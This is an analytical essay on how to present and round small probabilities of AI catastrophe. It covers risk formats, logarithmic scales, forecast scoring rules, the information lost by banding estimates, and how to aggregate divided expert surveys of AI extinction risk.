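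Forecasting Research Institute and Morris describe an argument that, if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a cautious government should treat the smaller estimate of a catastrophe's probability as if it were the larger one. The commenter who wanted to ask for orders of magnitude objected that people probably say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%. That is plausible for an open question with no examples, but the survey with examples shows that people can also be led to very small numbers quite easily.

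### "1 in X" and changing denominators

Readers react differently to equal probabilities written in different forms, such as 1 in 200 and 5 in 1,000. In seven experiments on medical risks, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues found that a probability seemed larger and more alarming in the first form (*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*).

Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it smaller. Across 11 comparisons with 1,131 people, it averaged 0.42 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of "1 in 200" would rate the risk higher than a random reader of "5 in 1,000" about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. In experiments that asked for a numerical estimate instead of a verbal rating, the effect was less than half as large, though the "1 in X" version still made people slightly more willing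 to cancel a trip abroad.

Numeracy (skill with numbers) did not change the size of the effect, nor did age, gender or a tendency to think twice before answering. A developer therefore can't assume that "1 in X" is safe to use with an educated audience.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) says that people see less risk in a frequency with a small first number, such as 1 in 20, than in an equal one with a larger first number. It also cites a finding that risks seem smaller as percentages than as frequencies. The contradiction may come from differences between the tasks. A writer doesn't need to resolve it, because both effects arise when the same probability is written with different numbers, and using the same denominator throughout avoids them.

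A fixed denominator also makes risks easier to compare than the "1 in X" format, in which a larger X means a smaller risk. Risks of 1 in 200, 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 40,000 become 500, 67 and 2.5 in 100,000, and a reader can see that the first is 200 times the last.

However, no single denominator suits every band. If a report covers both a 10% risk and a 1-in-10-million risk, the first becomes 1 million in 10 million, which is harder to read than 10%. An assessor could put risks of very different sizes in separate tables, each with its own denominator, or also print percentages for the more likely risks.

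### Logarithmic graphs

Newspapers and governments printed many logarithmic graphs during the COVID-19 pandemic. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, showed people the same data on deaths with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* reports that people who saw the logarithmic version understood less accurately how the pandemic had developed and made worse predictions. The two groups also differed in how worried they were and in which policies they preferred.

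The effect of logarithmic scales on policy views is less certain than their effect on comprehension. In a Canadian experiment with graphs of COVID-19 cases, the choice of axis made no difference to support for confinement. Someone who has followed the news for weeks may misread a graph without changing their mind about a lockdown, and the result may also depend on which policy the researchers ask about.

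Romano and colleagues recommend that the media and government agencies use linear graphs. This is sound advice for graphs of deaths over a few months, but not for risks that range from 10% down to 1 in a million, because a linear axis squeezes the small risks together near zero.

A chart of separate risks also avoids one difficulty of the pandemic graphs, because it shows no trend over time that readers could misread. On a logarithmic axis, steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, and a slowing epidemic can look nearly flat while thousands more people die each week.

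The spacing on a logarithmic scale can still mislead readers. Suppose a 10-centimetre axis runs from 1 in a million to 100%, with 1.7 centimetres for each tenfold band. Halving a 40% chance of extinction moves the point by half a centimetre, and so does halving a 0.0004% chance. The first change prevents 1.6 billion expected deaths and the second prevents 16,000. Printing the expected deaths next to each point would show this difference, but whether readers use the extra numbers would have to be tested.

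### Earthquakes, asteroids and side effects

Like CARMA's risk levels, several well-known scales express orders of magnitude as a digit or a word. Each whole step in earthquake magnitude represents ten times as much ground motion on the seismograph and about 32 times as much energy. A magnitude 8 earthquake therefore releases about 1,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 6, although 8 is only a third more than 6. On CARMA's scale, a risk level of 8 typically means between 400 and 8,000 times as many expected deaths as a level of 6.

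People who live in earthquake zones can learn from experience what the digits mean. They know that a 4 rattles the windows and a 7 can bring down buildings, which gives them the comparisons that Kunreuther and colleagues found necessary. Nobody has lived through a range of AI catastrophes with risk levels attached, so documents that use the digits would have to explain what each one means.

The Torino scale rates asteroids from 0 to 10 by combining the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. The rating depends heavily on certainty. A certain impact that would cause local destruction is an 8, while a large asteroid that might cause a global catastrophe can't score above 7. If that asteroid had a 50% chance of killing a billion people, its expected deaths would be 500 times those from a certain impact that killed a million. The order makes sense for deciding whom to evacuate first,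 but it would mislead anyone who used the scores to compare the sizes of the risks.

European drug leaflets use something even closer to the bands in this field:

| Label | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | less than 1 in 10,000 |

The middle three bands each span a factor of ten. Like the climate panel's terms, their names are easily misread. In experiments, people who see only the word "common" typically guess a chance well above the band's upper limit of 10%.

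Leaflets therefore add a number, usually in the form "may affect up to 1 in 10 people". This is better than the word alone, but the denominator changes with every label, and the phrase leaves out the lower end of the band. A patient who takes "up to 1 in 10" as the estimate will overstate the risk of a 1-in-90 side effect by a factor of nine. An AI developer who used this format for a band from 0.1% to 1% would write "up to 1 in 100", and readers would not learn that the risk could be as low as 1 in 1,000.

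### Officials and trained analysts

Most of these experiments used members of the public, so they show how readers respond when a newspaper prints an AI risk estimate. But the people who act on risk assessments are mainly officials, executives and analysts, and there is little evidence about how they respond.

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" format with examples on superforecasters or specialists. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on both groups, because superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities and most of the specialists already had considered views. This is reasonable, but a smaller effect could still be large. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would reduce a 1% estimate to about 1 in 60,000 or 1 in 75,000.

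Forecasters' track records also don't establish whether they can judge very small probabilities. Karger notes that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. A forecaster can be excellent at telling 40% from 60% with no practice at telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

Surveys of AI researchers have varied the wording of risk questions but not the answer format. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave each participant one of three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The versions differed in the cause and the time limit, but all began "What probability do you put on", so the results can't show how researchers would answer in odds.

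The other evidence is indirect. Earlier studies found that even experts have trouble with logarithmic graphs. Medical writers often use the "1 in X" format even though it makes risks seem larger, and it is the most common way of expressing a probability on the website of Britain's National Health Service. According to *High Stakes Decision Making*, chemical companies before the 1984 Bhopal disaster thought such an accident so unlikely that they disregarded it. This is an example of professionals treating a small probability as zero, but we can't tell from one disaster whether their estimate was wrong.

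Karger's example of an official is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. He recalls that a journalist asked her for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and that she said she had to be an optimist, then answered about 15%. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a senior official may use a number in the top tenfold band to express a lack of alarm.

### A way to present a small risk

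These findings suggest a format for reporting a banded AI risk. Here is an invented example:

"Attackers using this model are very unlikely to kill at least 1,000 people, anywhere in the world, between 2027 and 2031. The probability is between 10 and 100 chances in 100,000 (0.01% to 0.1%). For comparison, a fair coin has about 98 chances in 100,000 of landing heads 10 times in a row, and about 12 in 100,000 of landing heads 13 times in a row."

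The comparisons mark the two ends of the band, and any reader can check them. However, a run of heads doesn't evoke a feeling of danger. Deaths from lightning or car accidents do, but a writer who uses them has to say each time that the figures give one person's risk.

The period over which a probability is stated also affects how people read it. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) argue in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* that stating the total probability over a longer period could persuade more people to protect themselves, for example by buying flood insurance. A 1% yearly chance of a flood sounds negligible, but it amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years. They consider it an open question whether the effect lasts. An assessor could mislead readers by choosing a period that makes a risk look large or small, so the period should match the decision. For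 a regulator approving a model, that would be the years the approval covers.

| Part of the format | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| One denominator throughout | Experiments on medical and travel risks found a modest effect |
| A stated period | Chaudhry and colleagues see potential in longer periods, with doubts about how long the effect lasts |
| Comparisons on the same scale | Kunreuther and colleagues found that the public needs them to judge small risks |
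| A range beside the word | Budescu found that more readers then understand the word as intended |
| Percentages as well as frequencies | *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using several formats together |
| All of these together, for an AI risk | No published test seems to exist |

The format is for telling people about an estimate. An assessor who is still forming one should be more careful with comparisons, because they can pull the estimate towards their own values. It would be safer to ask for the estimate once without comparisons and once with comparisons spread over the whole scale, then record both answers. If the two are five bands apart, the assessor doesn't have an estimate to report yet.

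The institute has started to look for better methods. It planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they judge tiny probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. Karger also described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. The experiment had only a few hundred people's forecasts at that point, and Karger was not sure the result would hold up.

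Testing the presentation would be simpler, because nobody needs to know the true risk. Researchers could show officials two invented AI risks that differ by a factor of 100, in different formats, and ask which is larger and by roughly how much.

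## How much information banding loses

An assessor who reports "1% to 10%" instead of 3% leaves out whatever they knew about where in the band the risk lies. This loses very little if the 3% was a rough guess, but it may lose most of what they knew if the 3% came from good data.

### The error that rounding adds

Suppose a reader takes the logarithmic midpoint of a band as the estimate. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a tenfold band has a width of 1, so the assessor's own number can be up to 0.5 away from the midpoint. If every position in the band is equally likely, the average squared error from rounding to a band of width *w* is

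$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}x^2\,dx=\frac{w^2}{12}$$

The standard deviation is the square root of this, *w*/√12. For a tenfold band it is about 0.29 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.9.

The assessor's number was probably wrong before anyone rounded it. If that error has a standard deviation of *s* orders of magnitude and is independent of the rounding, the squares add, and the total error is

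$$\sqrt{s^2+\frac{w^2}{12}}$$

| Error before banding (orders of magnitude) | The same error as a factor | Total with tenfold bands | Total with fivefold bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

A tenfold band raises the total error by only 4% for an assessor who is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and by about 10% for one who is typically wrong by a factor of four. It triples the error for an assessor who is usually within 30% of the truth. Errors in estimates of extinction risk from AI are probably near the top of this range, while errors in estimates of common cybercrime losses could be nearer the bottom.

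The calculation assumes the true risks are spread evenly over many bands on the logarithmic scale. This assumption fails in the top band, since no probability can exceed 100%. The calculation also gives an average over many risks, and the error for a single estimate can be smaller or larger. Rounding a 3% estimate to the logarithmic midpoint of the 1% to 10% band, about 3.2%, barely changes it, while rounding a 9.5% estimate to the same midpoint lowers it by a factor of three.

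Nobody can measure *s* for extinction, because the true risk is unknown. The scatter among assessors is a poor substitute. Five people who read the same papers might agree to within 30% and all be wrong by a factor of ten. A band would then lose little information, even though it would seem to discard a precise consensus.

When errors are independent, a group's average is worth recording even if its members' estimates are crude. If 25 assessors each have an error of 1 order of magnitude, their average on the logarithmic scale has an error of 0.2 orders of magnitude. Banding every estimate before averaging raises this to only 0.21, because the rounding errors mostly cancel. Banding the average instead raises it to 0.35.

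### What happened when researchers rounded real forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured the loss directly, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a bin and measured how much this worsened its Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

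Using two bins corresponds to intelligence reports that state only what analysts "judge" to be true, and using three corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence. The researchers also tried seven equal bins and the seven unequal ranges in the American Directive 203.

| Bins | Mean loss, all forecasters | Mean loss, superforecasters | Median loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, from Directive 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
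| Seven, equal | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The percentages for superforecasters are very large partly because their scores were so good to begin with. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding the forecast to 7% makes the score about twelve times worse, even though 7% is also a good forecast.

The position of the bins mattered as well as their number. Directive 203 has narrow categories at the ends of the scale, and superforecasters lost far less information with it than with seven equal bins. This supports the narrow low bands on a logarithmic scale, but counts against the single band from 10% to 100%, which is wider than any bin in the study.

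The losses grow roughly with the square of the bin width. A comment on *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* argues that small random errors should affect scores in this way. Going from seven equal bins to three makes each bin 2.3 times as wide, so the loss should be about 5.4 times as large. The actual ratio was 6.2 for all forecasters and 5.8 for superforecasters. If the same rule holds on a logarithmic scale, fivefold bands would lose about half as much as tenfold ones.

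Comparing people who round with people who don't can mislead, because weaker forecasters may round more. *Rounding behaviour of professional macro forecasters* noted this possibility after finding that economists' rounded probabilities of a downturn were associated with lower accuracy. Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each forecast with a rounded copy of itself.

### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

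The results at the ends of the scale matter most for catastrophic risks, and they depend on who made the forecast. When the researchers rounded forecasts between 0% and 14% to the middle of that bin, superforecasters' median loss was 32%, compared with 1% for forecasts near even odds. For forecasters as a whole, the rounding improved the median score by 0.5%, or by 7.5% with a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

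According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. In the published results, this holds for superforecasters but not for the typical forecaster.

Rounding probably helped because it corrected overconfidence. Many people gave 0% or 1% to events that were more likely than that, and rounding to 7% reduced the error. Lewis (2023) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that rounding should not be expected to help, because it removes information. That is right for unbiased estimates, but rounding can help when it happens to correct a bias. Tenfold bands wouldn't correct this bias, because rounding to a logarithmic midpoint moves estimates down about as often as up.

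The study provides little evidence about probabilities below 1%. Its lowest equal bin covers everything up to 14%, and the researchers changed forecasts of 0% to 1% before they calculated logarithmic scores. The average forecast was also made 76 days before the question closed, while an estimate of AI risk may cover a decade or more.

The study gives some reason to think people can learn to be more precise. Forecasters who had an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, could support finer distinctions. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

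### Scoring rare-event forecasts

The Brier score is a poor test of very small probabilities because it depends on absolute differences. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it depends on ratios. Scores closer to zero are better on both measures.

| Score and outcome | Forecast of 1 in 1,000 | Forecast of 1 in 100,000 | Difference |
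|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event doesn't happen | 0.000001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, event happens | 0.998 | 0.99998 | 0.002 |
| Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | −0.001 | −0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | −6.9 | −11.5 | 4.6 |

If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 100,000 loses an average of 0.000001 on the Brier score. A forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 50% loses 0.01, ten thousand times as much. In a tournament that used the Brier score and included both kinds of question, the rare-event error would barely affect the rankings. With the logarithmic score, the average losses are 0.0036 and 0.020, so the loss from the rare-event error is about 18% as large as the other.

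A good Brier score on rare events can also be meaningless. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that the expected score depends on the true probabilities even when the forecasts match them exactly. For events with a 1-in-1,000 chance, a forecaster who always gives that probability averages 0.000999, and someone who always says 0% averages 0.001.

*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) argues for abandoning the score because of how it treats small probabilities. If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson thinks the forecast of zero is plainly worse, because it rules out something that will eventually happen. The logarithmic score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty the first time the event occurs. But Friedman and colleagues preferred the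 Brier score partly because 19% of their forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and a single mistake among these would have made an average logarithmic score infinitely bad.

The choice of score depends on which errors matter. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a major hurricane, where a 0.1% chance may not be worth preparing for, a 1% chance could justify significant preparations, and a 10% chance could mean mandatory evacuation. Someone who would act differently at each of these levels needs a score that distinguishes between them.

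### How many observations it takes

No scoring rule can reliably distinguish between two forecasts when too few events have occurred. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000 using 10,000 simulated observations. The higher figure is comparable to the chance a model gave for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. When the true chance was 1 in 1,000, the comparison was inconclusive 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% with the logarithmic score. When the true chance was 1 in 3,000, it was inconclusive about 85% of the time with either score.

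The two scores performed similarly because every observation had the same probability, so the number of earthquakes was the only evidence. The logarithmic score's main advantage is that it keeps common events from outweighing rare ones in an average.

Counting events can distinguish two risks a factor of ten apart if there are enough trials. Suppose the chance of an event is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per trial, and a tester chooses the higher figure after seeing three or more events. In 6,300 independent trials, the expected number of events is 6.3 at the higher risk and 0.63 at the lower. The tester has about a 5% chance of wrongly choosing the lower figure and a 3% chance of wrongly choosing the higher one.

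| Chances to tell apart | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | about 630,000 |

Two risks in adjacent bands can be very close. Risks of 0.9% and 1.1% fall on opposite sides of a band edge, but telling them apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction takes about 27,000 trials.

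An AI service can provide thousands of trials a second for estimating how often users notice faults, but each year provides only one trial for estimating the risk of a global catastrophe. A year without a catastrophe is only about 0.1% more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 than if it is 1 in 1,000. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, because it is 100 times as likely at the higher risk, but nobody would be alive to revise the estimate if the catastrophe were extinction.

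Asking many questions about AI disasters would help less than it seems, because one development could determine most of the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar problem with questions about American politics. A forecaster could guess who will win the presidential election and base every other answer on that guess, which gives a 50% chance of an excellent score and a 50% chance of a terrible one.

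*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) argues that evaluators should use all the available cases, including those where nothing extreme happened. If they wait for a disaster and then credit whoever gave it the highest probability, someone who predicts catastrophe every year will look skilled.

### Changes that disappear and changes that look too large

Suppose a developer starts with an 8% risk and cuts the risk by 20% with each new release. After nine releases the risk is 1.07%, which is still in the 1% to 10% band. The tenth release brings it to 0.86%, which is in the 0.1% to 1% band. A reader who saw only the bands would think that the first nine releases made no progress and that the tenth cut the risk tenfold.

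If risks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance that an improvement moves a risk into a lower band is the size of the improvement divided by the width of the band, both in orders of magnitude. With tenfold bands, halving a risk changes its band about 30% of the time, and a 20% cut does so about 10% of the time. The loss is greatest when a decision depends on a single risk, and smaller across a long list. If a developer cuts 100 separate risks by 20% each, about ten will drop a band, so the average movement will be about right.

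A risk can also move to a different band without changing. If two assessors are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and their errors are independent, they will put the same risk in different tenfold bands about a third of the time. A safety team that reassesses a model and finds it one band lower should check whether the model improved or the assessor changed. Band edges can reverse the ranking of two risks, and they give developers a reason to aim for estimates just below them.

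Friedman and colleagues accept that a shift of a few percentage points often doesn't matter to a decision. They argue for keeping that precision because officials make many such decisions, some will depend on small differences, and nobody can always tell in advance which ones.

### Recording the estimate beside the band

Assessors can remedy this by reporting the original number and its range with the band, as in "Band: 1% to 10%. Best estimate: 3%. 80% range: 0.5% to 12%." Later assessors can then see a fall from 8% to 2% within the same band, and anyone who multiplies several estimates can use the original numbers. Multiplying four banded factors instead would add a rounding error of about 0.58 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.8.

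Discarding the number can have serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, as Friedman and colleagues recount. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable.

The objection is that printing "3%" brings back the precision the band was meant to avoid. Readers may quote the number and drop the range, and an exact-looking figure can make a guess seem like expert knowledge. Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that "Concerns about 'false precision' can be real", although she thought coarse categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate.

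Lewis would state the precise estimate along with its resilience, meaning how much the assessor expects it to change with more work. An assessor might give a 12% chance of a famine and add that another five hours of research would probably change the estimate by six percentage points. A reader learns much more about the quality of the evidence from this than from seeing 12% rounded to 10%. Resilience is harder to apply to AI extinction, where five more hours of reading might barely change an estimate that is still wrong by a factor of ten. A range for the risk itself would be more useful there.

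The objection is strongest when the analyst never had a number. Someone using CARMA's scale might choose a band by comparing a disaster with the reference examples, whereas Friedman and colleagues assume that analysts must place a judgment on the number line before they can choose a category. Asking the scale's user for a best estimate afterwards would only produce an invented number. They should record the comparison and any neighbouring bands they could not rule out.

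When a number exists, the assessor can round it to 1%, 3%, 10% and so on. These steps are half an order of magnitude wide, so rounding adds an error of only 0.14 orders of magnitude. If the assessor is typically wrong by a factor of two, this raises total error by 11%, compared with 39% for a tenfold band. The summary can show the band, so that the number doesn't distract a busy reader. The technical record can keep the rounded estimate and its range, so that the next assessor doesn't have to guess the number.

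## Expert estimates of AI risk that span several bands

Surveys of AI experts collect dozens or hundreds of estimates, which usually span several bands. Reporting the results as one band or one number means choosing whose views to leave out.

### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline, and 1,321 researchers answered it in October 2023. Their median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

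AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got a response rate of about 10%. It thinks the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it looked for participants.

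Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed the 2023 questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that four versions of the question produced similar medians, 5% for three and 10% for the other. This is a good response to concerns about particular wording, but asking about extinction at all may make it seem more likely. Portfolio reports that when a different study let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. The results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

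Two smaller surveys followed in autumn 2026. Cybernews, a news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others called it low. A third group, which an average of the estimates would leave out, thought too little was known to give a number.

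Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about a milder outcome in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. They surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 about 24 risks, such as false information and AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Assuming nobody added new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities.

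These thresholds aren't equivalent, because at the $10 million per death that CARMA's scale mostly uses, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths rather than a million. An expert who pictured a huge financial loss was therefore estimating a very different event from one who pictured a million deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered far larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues report its estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as roughly 3%. But Kauk notes that specialists and superforecasters differed by about an order of magnitude. If the 3% describes the specialists, the superforecasters were near 0.3%, one tenfold band lower.

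| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Roughly 3%, with a tenfold gap between groups |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | AI catastrophe | This century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |
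| 50 Nordic experts, autumn 2026 | Extinction or similar loss of control | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%, and some gave no estimate |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | Late 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

### How the events get mixed up

News reports often merge these events. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median AI researcher's view as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if development continues. The AI Impacts question also covered disempowerment that leaves people alive, and it wasn't conditional on continued development.

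NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduces the work of Saeri and colleagues to a single 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. This is too low, because 18 risks each had an estimated chance of at least 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Adding up the average estimates for all 24 risks would give too high a figure, because the risks overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

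Deadlines can also change when an estimate is summarized. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a chance of more than 10% that AI wipes out humanity "this decade", but the article quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", which runs to 2036.

Individual experts also attach different conditions to their estimates. Irving's 50% has no deadline. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Putting the two numbers in one band would suggest much more agreement than there is.

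### One number for two camps

Even when experts answer the same question, the risk band can depend on how their answers are combined. If half of a panel puts the risk at 0.1% and the other half at 20%, the arithmetic mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.4%.

| Method | Result | Tenfold band |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.05% | 10–100% |
| Geometric mean | 1.4% | 1–10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 1–10% |
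| Median, after one more sceptic joins | 0.1% | 0.1–1% |
| Median, after one more worried expert joins | 20% | 10–100% |
| Maximum | 20% | 10–100% |

Neither mean matches any expert's estimate, and the geometric mean falls in a band that no expert chose. The median matches an expert's estimate, but adding one panellist can change it by a factor of 200.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice for calculating expected harm for someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right about AI. It gives about 800 million expected deaths, compared with about 110 million for the geometric mean. However, high estimates dominate it. If every sceptic lowered their estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion, the mean would fall only from 10.05% to 10%.

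The geometric mean makes more sense if all the experts are estimating the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But very low answers pull it down sharply. If a ten-person panel has five people in each camp and one sceptic switches to one in a billion, the geometric mean falls from 1.4% to about 0.35%. A single answer of 0% makes it zero. At least one in 20 researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered 0% or something that rounds to it, so an analyst would have to replace those answers with a small positive number, and the choice would affect the result.

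Taking the geometric mean of the odds has another advantage. If both camps see new evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by ten, the combined estimate rises to about 13.7%, whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, combining first gives 53%, while updating first gives 36%.

The problem also occurs in real surveys. The 2023 survey's median of 5% and mean of 16.2% fall in different tenfold bands. CARMA's rule of keeping the highest estimate wouldn't help, because at least one researcher answered 100%. The rule might work for a small team that has discussed its reasons, but in a survey of a thousand people the result mostly reflects the most extreme respondent.

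Plotting each expert's answer avoids the choice of method and would show two separate peaks for the divided panel. Saeri and colleagues instead plot the average of the experts' probability distributions for each risk. If half the experts gave catastrophe no chance and the other half gave it 43%, the average would be the same as if everyone had said 21.5%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* shows only a single point for each risk.

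The published figures do contain a clue about the spread. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval expresses uncertainty about the average, and it would shrink if more experts joined, even if they never agreed. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the standard deviation of their individual answers was roughly

$$\frac{26.4-16.9}{2\times 1.96}\times\sqrt{n}\approx 14\text{ to }31\text{ percentage points}$$

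That is a wide spread around an average of 21.5%, which is consistent with Saeri and colleagues' observation that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Someone who asks a language model for a quick summary of expert opinion may therefore be misled into seeing a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

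### Disagreement inside the top band

Bands can also hide a split without any averaging, because experts who give 10%, 50% and 95% all share the top band.

Two people who estimate the risk at 10% and 95% are in the same band, but they disagree more than two people at 0.1% and 10%, whose estimates are two bands apart. Evidence would have to multiply the odds by 171 to move someone from 10% to 95%, but only by 111 to move them from 0.1% to 10%.

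The two estimates also call for different remedies. Bringing the risk down to 1% would take safeguards that cut the odds of disaster by a factor of 11 if the risk starts at 10%, and by a factor of almost 1,900 if it starts at 95%. The person at 10% might reasonably hope to achieve this with better testing and monitoring, while the person at 95% would probably want developers to stop.

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists public figures' estimates of AI risk, including around 20% for Elon Musk and 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, falls outside this range and considers disaster "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Part of the spread may come from definitions, since some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. But definitions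 can't plausibly explain the whole gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

### Disagreements about AI and about politics

Some apparent disagreements about AI risk are about what governments will do. A commenter on Hanania points out that optimistic forecasts may already assume that regulators will ban or restrict the technology. Suppose two experts both think the risk is 20% without strong regulation and 1% with it. One thinks regulation is 95% likely, which gives an overall risk of about 2%. The other thinks it is 10% likely, which gives about 18% and puts the two experts in different bands.

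Saeri and colleagues asked experts for separate estimates under different policies. Assuming cost-effective safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. However, the researchers described these safeguards only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ones.

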